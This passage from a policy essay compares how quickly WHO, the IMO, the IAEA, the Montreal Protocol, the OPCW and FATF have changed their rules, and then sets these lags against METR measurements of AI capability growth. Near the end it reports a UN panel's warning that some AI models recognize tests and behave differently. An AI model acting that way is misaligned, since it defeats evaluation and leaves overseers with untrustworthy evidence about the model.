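On March 28, 2020, WHO stated on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. WHO based its advice on the view that the virus spreads mainly through contaminated surfaces and through droplets that fall to the ground within a meter or two. If that is right, people can protect themselves with distance, clean hands and ordinary masks. But if the virus also floats in much smaller particles called aerosols, someone can catch it from across a room, and ventilation and close-fitting respirators become much more important.

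In July 2020, 239 scientists signed an open letter asking health authorities to recognize airborne spread of COVID-19. Within days WHO conceded that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. In April 2021 Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and colleagues set out ten lines of evidence for airborne spread in *The Lancet*. People had infected others in neighboring hotel rooms without ever meeting them, the virus spread far more indoors than outdoors, and hospital staff had caught it while wearing protection against droplets. At the end of that month WHO changed its public advice to say that people could catch the virus by inhaling aerosols, and in December 2021 it added the word "airborne" to the same web page. Counting from March 2020, these changes took 13 months and about 21 months.

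In August 2021 a journalist asked Peter Sandman, an adviser on communicating risk, to explain WHO's delay, and he later published his answer as *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long* (2022). Al Jazeera's *Two years of COVID* (2022) reported that in March 2022 critics still accused WHO of dithering.

WHO had reasons for its caution. Researchers had trouble growing live virus from air samples, and a WHO-funded review concluded in March 2021 that it could not draw a firm conclusion about airborne spread without samples that yielded live virus. In early 2020, each infected person passed the virus to two or three others on average, far fewer than with measles, a standard example of an airborne disease. Most known infections were among people who had been close together. Hospitals also use isolation rooms and respirators for diseases classified as "airborne", and respirators were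 very scarce in spring 2020.

Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. Infection at close range fits aerosols as well as droplets, because aerosols are most concentrated near the person breathing them out. Greenhalgh and colleagues also pointed out that there was little direct evidence that droplets were the main route. WHO was demanding strong proof of airborne spread while keeping the droplet account, which had never met the same standard. A shortage of respirators was a good reason to ration them, but not to tell the public that the virus was not in the air, because people could have opened windows at almost no cost.

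The makeup of WHO's advisers probably mattered too. Specialists in hospital infection control were prominent among them, while many critics were engineers and physicists who study how particles move. Barnett and Finnemore would have expected trouble from a group with such similar training. That explanation comes largely from the critics, who were parties to the dispute. Stronger testimony comes from Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist until November 2022, who said on leaving that she regretted not calling the virus airborne much earlier.

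In April 2024 WHO published new terminology agreed with several public health agencies. It dropped the old division between droplets and aerosols at a diameter of five micrometers and treated infectious particles as a continuous range of sizes. WHO had explicitly given up a belief about causes, four years after the dispute began. Most of the delay came from WHO's staff and the experts they chose to consult, and none from member governments.

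### Fewer people, less expertise

WHO, which consulted too narrow a range of experts in 2020, now has fewer experts of its own. The United States supplied around 18 percent of its funding, according to The New Arab's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows* (2025). In January 2025 the United States announced that it would leave WHO, and it completed the process a year later. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a US government statement, cited WHO's mishandling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from its members' political influence. The government also withdrew all its personnel from WHO. It left $278 million in dues unpaid, and CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* (2026) reported that WHO regards the withdrawal as incomplete until the United States pays.

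WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 to $4.2 billion. Its regular staff fell from 9,463 at the end of 2024 to 8,569 a year later, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Gender Parity Dips Amidst Staff Cuts* (2026). Many departures took effect only in 2026. *WHO Cutting Up to 25% of Staff by June 2026* (Fletcher, 2025) reported an official projection of about 7,360 staff by mid-2026, the lowest since 2014. Headquarters would lose 28 percent of its staff and the African region 25 percent. The two most junior professional grades would shrink by 37 percent, which is worrying because WHO needs people with recent training.

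These figures don't measure expertise directly. WHO also employed the equivalent of more than 8,000 full-time consultants and other non-staff workers in 2024, and its report to members did not include the number who were leaving. A consultant may know as much as an official whose post no longer exists, but is less likely to still be at WHO when that knowledge is needed in the next outbreak.

Even so, there are signs of damage. WHO missed its targets on about half of the 121 indicators it uses to judge its staff's output, and in 2026 it attributed part of the slowdown to financial pressure and the reorganization. The committee overseeing its emergencies program warned that the cuts risked repeating the mistakes that followed the 2008 crisis (Health Policy Watch, 2026). The reform after Ebola was meant to fix one of those mistakes.

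During the 2026 Ebola epidemic, Jeremy Konyndyk, a former American disaster-relief official, told NPR that WHO's shrinking budget had reduced its emergency division (Michigan Public, 2026). American officials replied that the United States was still funding the Ebola response and that WHO had been "a little late" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). No one has shown that WHO would have found the virus sooner with more staff. The American withdrawal from WHO does seem to have delayed warning to the United States, whose disease control agency learned of the outbreak only on May 14, nine days after WHO's alert.

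WHO's finances have since steadied. UN News (2026) reported in February that it had raised about 85 percent of its core budget, helped by an increase in dues that members agreed to after COVID-19 to make WHO less dependent on gifts. Emergency preparedness was among the areas still short of money. In September Tedros denied that WHO was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts, according to the Russian agency RIA Novosti. Donors still decide where much of the money goes. Think Global Health noted that only 8 percent of the $2.5 billion in pledges used for the program budget was fully flexible or given for a broad theme, which makes it hard for WHO to hire people to work on problems that donors haven't noticed yet.

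### Guidance on AI in health

WHO has been fairly quick to issue advice on artificial intelligence. In June 2021, after two years of consulting outside experts, it published *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, which set out six principles, including protecting patients' autonomy and making someone accountable for errors. In October 2023 it advised regulators on matters such as testing AI products and documenting how developers built them.

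ChatGPT appeared between these two documents, in November 2022. WHO urged caution about such systems in May 2023. In January 2024 it published guidance on large multimodal models, which are general-purpose systems that can take in text, images and other kinds of data. The guidance included more than 40 recommendations to governments, developers and health services, such as having independent auditors check the systems after release. This detailed guidance came just under 14 months after ChatGPT, about as long as WHO took to accept that people could inhale the coronavirus and far less time than any of its rule changes took.

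WHO could publish the guidance quickly partly because it is not binding. WHO did not ask its members to adopt regulations, and a government that disagrees with the guidance can ignore it. The guidance also kept the six principles of 2021 and applied them to a new kind of product, so it was adaptation. That was probably the right response, since chatbots had not made patient autonomy less important.

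WHO's own use of the technology went less well. In April 2024 it launched SARAH, a chatbot that gives health advice through an animated face. Journalists soon found that it got medical facts wrong. Its model's training data ended in September 2021, and it said an Alzheimer's drug was still in trials, though American regulators had approved the drug in 2023.

The guidance covers AI as a tool of medicine and public health, and gives WHO no say over how companies build or release the most capable general-purpose systems. But the health regulations already cover one danger those systems may bring. Since 2007 the regulations have applied to disease of any origin, so a government that found an outbreak of a virus designed with AI would have to report it under the same four questions as SARS. The closed list of 1981 would not have required a report.

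## Which international bodies have changed their rules quickly?

After SARS, WHO's members took a little over four years to replace a closed list of diseases with rules covering any serious outbreak. Other bodies have changed binding rules faster after a sudden shock, in one case in 27 months. Their speed depended partly on which legal routes were open to them, since some are much faster than others.

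### Six ways to change a rule

The slowest way to change an international body's rules is usually an amendment that governments must ratify. Diplomats adopt a text, and then each government has to accept it formally, often after a vote in parliament. Members can change anything in a treaty this way, including the body's purposes, but a government that does nothing delays the change as much as one that refuses. In November 1993, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, agreed to enlarge its governing council. According to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, a legal reference work, the amendment took effect in November 2002. Members agreed to enlarge the council again in December 2021, but that change was still not in force by mid-2026.

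Members can instead write a protocol, a separate agreement that adds to a treaty and binds only the states that join it. Reluctant governments can't stop the others from going ahead, but they can choose not to join.

IMO's members turned to tacit acceptance, which treats a government's silence as consent, after their earlier amendments stalled. Between 1966 and 1973 they adopted amendments to the main treaty on ship safety six times, but none won enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 they had to write a new treaty that included all of them. Under that treaty, an amendment to most of the technical chapters takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object. IMO's *Conventions* gives the usual time to take effect as 18 to 24 months. It can be longer, partly because members group many safety amendments into four-year cycles. One set from May 2016 took effect only in January 2020,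 according to i-law.

Some treaties let members vote on changes that bind even those who voted against them. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Its members call these changes "adjustments". Other treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, keep their technical lists in an annex that has its own procedure for changes.

The quickest route is to issue a standard or guidance that has no legal force. Members or staff can do this as soon as they agree, as WHO's staff did with their advice on AI in health. But it works only if governments want to follow it or fear the consequences of not doing so.

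| Route | Who can block it | What it can change | Time from adoption to legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratified amendment | Enough states to keep acceptances below the threshold, and in some treaties a single state | Anything | 9 years for IMO's 1993 amendment |
| New protocol | Nobody, but any state can stay out | Adds duties for states that join | 7 months to over 25 years for the nuclear inspection protocol |
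| Tacit acceptance (ship safety) | More than a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage | Most technical chapters | Usually 18 to 24 months |
| Binding adjustment (ozone) | More than a third of those voting, or half of either the richer or the developing countries | Limits and dates for chemicals already covered | 8 to 10 months in the early 1990s |
| Technical annex (chemical weapons) | One state can force a decision by the full membership, where more than a third can block | Lists and other technical or administrative matters | 180 days after official notice |
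| Non-binding standard | Depends on the body, often any member | Anything, without legal force | None needed |

### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not using them to make weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons sign an agreement with the agency that covers all their nuclear material. Until 1991 inspectors focused on the material and sites that governments had declared. This made sense if a government that wanted a bomb would take material from its declared stocks.

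Iraq had a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had regularly visited its declared sites. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. During the second inspection that year, Iraqis removed equipment after the chief inspector had ordered them to leave everything in place. Inspectors photographed some of the equipment, and the IAEA concluded that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium. That September, inspectors found documents proving that Iraq had a major program to design and build nuclear weapons.

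The agency's governing board first reinterpreted its existing powers, much as the IMF's board did with surveillance. In 1992 it called on governments to report a new nuclear site when they decided to build it, rather than shortly before nuclear material arrived. To make larger changes, staff started a program in 1993 that they called "93+2" because they expected it to take two years. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the second part of the program needed a new protocol to formally expand the agency's mandate.

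Lawyers still disagree about how much of this required a new agreement. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, argued that the existing agreements already allowed inspectors to look for undeclared material, relying mainly on board resolutions from just after the Gulf War. *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), on the blog Arms Control Law, disputes this. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), on the same blog, supports that response by citing a study of the talks, which found that the need for new legal authority was fundamental to many of the debates. If Rockwood was right, the agency could have moved faster by relying on its board. But a government that has not consented to a new interpretation may refuse to follow it, as Iran did in 2007 when it stopped applying the 1992 rule on reporting new sites.

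The protocol talks stalled because countries with large nuclear industries, including Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, objected that the new inspections would not apply to the United States. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the deadlock ended when President Clinton promised to apply them as fully as possible in the United States. The board approved the Additional Protocol on May 15, 1997, almost six years after the discovery in Iraq. It requires governments to report on much more of their nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice.

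Each country then decided for itself whether to join. IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* gives the dates. Australia's protocol took effect in December 1997, and most of the European Union's older members followed together in April 2004. Clinton's promise became binding on the United States only in January 2009, and Iraq, whose program had prompted the protocol, joined in 2012. By the end of 2024 the protocol was in force in 143 countries. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria had not signed one.

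Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021. The EU (2026) told the agency's board that Iran's lack of cooperation had left the agency unable to verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared. A voluntary protocol is weakest in the cases that matter most, because a government with something to hide has the most reason to stay out.

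This is still the clearest case of learning among the five. The agency and its members stopped believing that checking declared material was enough, and the Arms Control Association describes the result as a shift from counting known quantities to building a full picture of a country's nuclear program. But it was also among the slowest of the cases here that led to binding rules.

### Ozone limits that tighten by agreement

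In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It took effect in January 1989.

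Those cuts were already too small. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists concluded that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Members agreed in London in June 1990 to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

Members at the London meeting used two legal routes to change the rules. They tightened the limits on CFCs by adjustment, which bound every party in March 1991, about eight months later. Controlling more chemicals and creating a fund to help developing countries required an amendment, which took effect in August 1992, about 25 months after the meeting, and only for the countries that had ratified it. The comparison is unusually clean because the same governments agreed to both changes on the same day, so the legal route explains most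 of the difference.

Members could use adjustments well because they had regular advice. The protocol requires them to review their controls at least every four years, with advice from expert panels on the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and technology and economics. The technology panel and its committees include engineers from companies that use the chemicals, who have a conflict of interest but also know which substitutes work. Politics still influenced decisions. American farmers, for example, kept getting exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide for about a decade after the 2005 deadline.

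Adjusting a limit is adaptation, since only the numbers change. After that, the Montreal Protocol's members came closest to learning in 2016. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali that October, members agreed to phase down HFCs, which gave the ozone treaty a climate purpose. This required an amendment because adjustments apply only to chemicals the treaty already covers. The Kigali Amendment took effect in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

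### New nerve agents on the chemical weapons list

On March 4, 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, a nerve agent from one of several families that Soviet scientists began developing in the 1970s. The British government blamed Russia, which denied it. In late June, a woman in a nearby town sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same poison, and she died in early July.

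The Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibited the attack, because it bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people. It also lists chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection, but Novichoks were not on the lists, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, could not require anyone to report them. The lists had not changed since the convention took effect in 1997.

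According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations, partly for fear of exposing their sources and partly to avoid advertising a new weapon. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet program, published the chemical structures in a book in 2009. This removed much of the reason for secrecy, but members still did nothing until the attack in Salisbury.

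Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention then used its annex procedure. Under *Article XV*, a change recommended by the OPCW's Executive Council passes unless a member objects within 90 days. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks. Russia made a rival proposal that included two families of carbamates, unrelated nerve agents that the United States had once studied as weapons. The council backed the joint proposal in January 2019. In February it declined to recommend Russia's, and in April Russia objected to the joint proposal.

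Without that objection, the new entries would probably have taken effect around October 2019. Instead, the dispute went to the annual conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. Russia could therefore delay the change but not veto it. It first tried to merge its proposal with the joint one, but the joint one's sponsors refused. In September it dropped the part of its proposal that OPCW staff had found did not meet the criteria for listing. On November 27, 2019, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) confirms that date. The changes became binding on every member 27 months after the poisoning, on June 7, 2020.

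The effect on practice is harder to judge. Members do not have to declare sites that they have dismantled. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the research center where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. The new entries also left out another family of agents that Mirzayanov had described. In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the list.

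Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, called the change "a technical fix" and stressed the limits of using lists to enforce a general ban. The change was clearly adaptation, because the members did not revise any belief about chemical weapons, and the general ban meant they did not need to.

### Money-laundering standards for cryptocurrency

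The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It is not based on a treaty, and its recommendations aren't legally binding. Governments follow them largely because FATF and its regional partner bodies grade each country's rules, and FATF publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks tend to be more cautious with customers from those countries.

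Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, dates from 2009. FATF reported on the risks of virtual currencies in 2014 and issued guidance in 2015. After prices soared in 2017, the finance ministers of the G20, a group of major economies, asked FATF in March 2018 to review its standards. That October, FATF's members extended Recommendation 15, on new technologies, to cryptocurrencies and to companies that exchange, transfer or hold them. In June 2019 they adopted detailed rules that require countries to license or register these companies and supervise them. The companies must also pass on the names of the sender and recipient when they transfer funds, as banks do.

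The members agreed on the principle within seven months and on the details within fifteen, faster than in any of the other cases. Countries have been much slower to put the rules into practice. FATF (2026) reported that by April 2026 assessors had graded 149 countries and territories on the new rules. One was fully compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 not compliant. After seven and a half years, about a third had met most of a standard that their own governments had broadly endorsed.

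The share of places rated largely compliant rose from 23 percent in 2022 to 34 percent in 2026, but assessors had graded far fewer places in 2022, so the two figures cover different groups. The grades also measure laws and powers, which are easier to put in place than to use. In a 2026 survey, 83 percent of respondents said they had passed laws requiring companies to pass on names, but almost half of those with such laws had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under them. Respondents graded themselves, and 58 of the 205 countries and territories in FATF's network did not reply, so the true figures are probably worse.

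Some governments banned the business, and the share of respondents with a full or partial ban rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 23 percent in 2026. FATF allows bans but warned that they are hard to enforce. Enforcement is even harder for software-based exchanges with no obvious company in charge, and only two places had licensed or registered any.

This was also adaptation, and it was sensible. FATF's members already believed that criminals need intermediaries to move money and that governments should make those intermediaries identify their customers. They applied these beliefs to a new kind of intermediary. The approach fits poorly where the technology removes the intermediary, and FATF's standards do not cover services that are truly decentralized.

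### Shipping and the ship without a crew

IMO's members have used tacit acceptance for both fast and slow changes, so shipping provides a test of how much the procedure matters. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments worried that terrorists might use a ship as a weapon. In December 2002 IMO's members adopted a security code requiring ships and ports to assess threats, write security plans and appoint security officers. It took effect in July 2004, less than three years after the attacks.

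IMO's safety committee began studying autonomous ships, which computers steer or people control from shore, in 2017. The committee finished reviewing the existing treaties in 2021 and found many rules that assume a master and crew on board. It was unclear, for example, whether someone controlling a ship from an office could be its master. In 2022 members planned a non-binding code for 2024 and a binding one in force by 2028. By 2025 they had postponed the non-binding code to 2026 and planned to adopt the binding one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

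Tacit acceptance would account for only 18 months of those fifteen years. Members need most of the rest to work out what the rules should be and try a voluntary code before making it binding. The delay is partly reasonable, since few autonomous ships are in service and rules written too early could fit them badly. Some of it is also hard to avoid. The security code added duties to a system that everyone understood, but for ships without crews, members have to settle who is responsible when something goes wrong.

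### What the quick cases had in common

The table counts from the event that pushed members to act.

| Change | Earlier warning | Trigger | Members agreed | In effect | Time from trigger to effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear inspection protocol | Few public doubts about Iraq | Secret program found, mid-1991 | May 1997 | From December 1997, country by country | Over 6 years for the first country |
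| First ozone limits | CFC warning, 1974 | Antarctic findings, May 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3 years 8 months |
| End of CFCs by 2000 | None needed | Scientists' report, March 1988 | June 1990 | March 1991 | 3 years |
| Novichoks listed | Structures published, 2009 | Salisbury, March 2018 | November 2019 | June 2020 | 2 years 3 months |
| Cryptocurrency standard | FATF report, 2014 | G20 request, March 2018 | October 2018 and June 2019 | No legal force | Unfinished after 8 years |
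| Ship and port security | Earlier hijackings at sea | Attacks of September 2001 | December 2002 | July 2004 | 2 years 10 months |

Most of these changes followed an event that nobody could ignore. There has been no such event for autonomous ships, which probably explains some of the delay in their rules. But counting from the event makes the quick cases look faster than they were. Nine years passed between the publication of the Novichok structures and the attack in Salisbury, and eleven between the warning about CFCs and the findings in Antarctica. In both cases experts had already noticed the problem, but it took a shock to make governments care.

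It also helped that members could check whether countries were complying. Laboratories can identify a nerve agent, and a country's CFC production can be measured. Scientists can also check production figures against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Undeclared nuclear work is harder to find, and inspectors need access that governments are reluctant to give.

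In each case, a small group of states could decide the outcome. A few countries made most of the world's CFCs, and FATF has only 38 members, though its standards reach about 200 countries and territories. The nuclear protocol had to wait until the United States satisfied five reluctant industrial countries. The pandemic treaty followed a far larger crisis than any of these changes did, but no small group of states could decide its outcome, and its annex is still unfinished.

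Finally, the procedures existed before the crisis, so OPCW's members didn't have to decide in 2018 how to change the list. They could not easily have agreed on a method while accusing one another of poisoning people. The 1990 London meeting is the best evidence that procedure matters in its own right, though the case of autonomous ships shows that it can't produce an agreement.

Several of these successes also depended on luck. Britain's main chemical defense laboratory, at Porton Down, is a few miles from Salisbury, so its experts could quickly identify a poison that few hospitals would have recognized. Novichoks reportedly had no peaceful use, so no industry had reason to defend them. Chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs at a reasonable cost, and some expected to profit from selling them. Inspectors found Iraq's program because Iraq had just lost a war, which gave them access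 that no peacetime agreement would have.

These cases are also a biased sample, since people remember the reforms that worked. For every shock that led to a quick rule, there may be several that led only to statements, so copying the features these cases share would not necessarily produce quick reform.

The legal routes help explain why most of the quick changes were adaptation. Treaty drafters let members skip ratification only for technical matters, because few governments would agree in advance to be bound by a change of purpose. When members wanted to rethink what they were doing, as with nuclear inspections in the 1990s or HFCs in 2016, they had to use a route that allowed each government to opt out.

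Drafters can reduce the need for later changes by writing a broad rule at the start. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so it covered Novichoks in 2018 without a change of wording. It also covered the agent that poisoned Navalny. But that agent was not on the treaty's lists of chemicals subject to inspection, so laboratories holding it did not have to declare it.

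## How fast would an international body have to move to keep up with AI?

The fastest treaty change described so far, the listing of Novichok nerve agents, took 27 months from the attack in Salisbury. Whether that would be fast enough for AI depends on how much frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, changes in that time. It also depends on how much of an international body's work has to change with those systems, since some rules stay useful long after the technology has changed.

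### Measuring the pace

Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving, because AI systems soon get nearly everything right and the scores no longer distinguish a good system from a better one. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no maximum score, called the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It is not the time the system spends working, since AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

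METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. The length of a task is the average time (a geometric mean) of the people who succeeded. Researchers then run each AI system six times on every task and fit a curve to the results:

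log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log(h ÷ t)

Here p is the system's chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and success and failure are equally likely, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

The curve describes an average over many tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

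Time horizons have recently risen faster than specialists expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50 percent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR published an update in November, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

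These values are rough, mainly because METR has had few long tasks. In March 2026, it had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours (METR, 2026), and a staff member's analysis found that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. In January, it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of 31 long tasks (METR, 2026). The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate for one model ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on the scoring. METR added longer tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still described capabilities as "getting harder to measure."

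The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves, and it matters more for judging how fast a body would have to move. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

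The same multiple can also be easier to achieve at some time horizons than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was easier than it looked, but this affects recent systems less because their horizons are well above 30 minutes.

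METR's tasks are also much tidier than most work. They have clear criteria for success, and the people who set the times were as new to each problem as a freelancer on the first day. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the result as a whole instead of running an automatic check. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

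### What a delay costs

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Some news reports left out the limit to certain software tasks. For example, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in the Express Tribune, described AI's "task complexity" as doubling, a broader claim than the evidence supports.

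If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L ÷ d) over a lag of L months. With the panel's range of doubling times, from 7 months down to 4, that factor is about 3 to 8 over 12 months, 11 to 64 over 24 months, and 1,250 to 262,000 over 72 months. The table applies the same calculation to some of the lags in earlier sections.

| Change | Lag from trigger | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 4 months |
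| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WHO guidance on general-purpose AI (non-binding) | 14 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| Novichoks listed | 27 months | 14 times | 108 times |
| End of CFCs by 2000 | 36 months | 35 times | 512 times |
| WHO's rules after SARS | 51 months | 156 times | About 6,900 times |
| Nuclear inspection protocol, first country | Over 72 months | At least 1,250 times | At least 262,000 times |

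The last rows are not forecasts, because the measure would lose its meaning long before 72 months had passed. Starting from a work week, growth over that period would give a horizon of between 25 and 5,000 years of one person's labor, and nobody could time a person on such a task. Timing many people working in parallel would not solve this, because METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

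Small differences in the doubling time also change the result greatly. With November's doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 4, growth over 72 months is about a million times instead of 262,000. The trend may not last, either. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress before 2030 could slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically.

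Even if these figures are wrong, a body that takes six years to agree on a rule would almost certainly apply it to AI systems very different from the ones its members first discussed.

If members could accept rules written for systems with a tenth of the current horizon, they would have between 13 and 23 months to notice a change, agree on a response and put it into practice. None of the binding changes in the table was that quick, though the WHO's advice on AI was.

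### AI that speeds up AI research

The doubling time could shrink if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

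*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an outside assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment also found that AI itself probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation implies AI far beyond human ability within a year.

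Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 3.6-month doubling time already includes whatever speed-up had happened by November, so it would be a mistake to halve it because of this finding.

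*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue the opposite. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than those on OpenAI's work and 41 times longer than those on Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

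OpenAI's agents succeeded at a little under half of tasks lasting two to four hours, while in METR's tidier tests, the task length at which AI systems succeed half the time is around 40 hours. This gap is a good reason to doubt that an AI system with a one-week horizon can do a week of an employee's work. OpenAI's results are weaker evidence about growth, since they cover only four months at one company. Even at the slow end of the UN panel's range, though, the horizon would grow 14-fold in the time it took to list the Novichoks.

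### Too early or too late

Slow change would matter less if governments could foresee problems. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but can't yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The IMF's members came close to committing themselves too early in 1997, when they nearly wrote into their treaty a belief about capital flows that they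 later gave up.

With AI, evidence can also go out of date before anyone acts on it, because test results for one model are only a limited guide to the next. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that models may have memorized the answers to public tests, and that some can recognize a test and behave differently. Longer-term effects are even harder to measure. The panel cited data showing that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 percent relative to others, and Danish data showing almost no effect. A body that waited for consistent findings might wait for years, and AI systems would have changed several times by then.

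Small, reversible steps are the best response to this problem. Requiring companies to report serious incidents takes little effort and produces evidence that members lack, and members can drop the requirement if nothing comes of it. A mistaken ban on a type of system would do much more harm, so a ban needs stronger evidence.

### Rules that age fast and rules that don't

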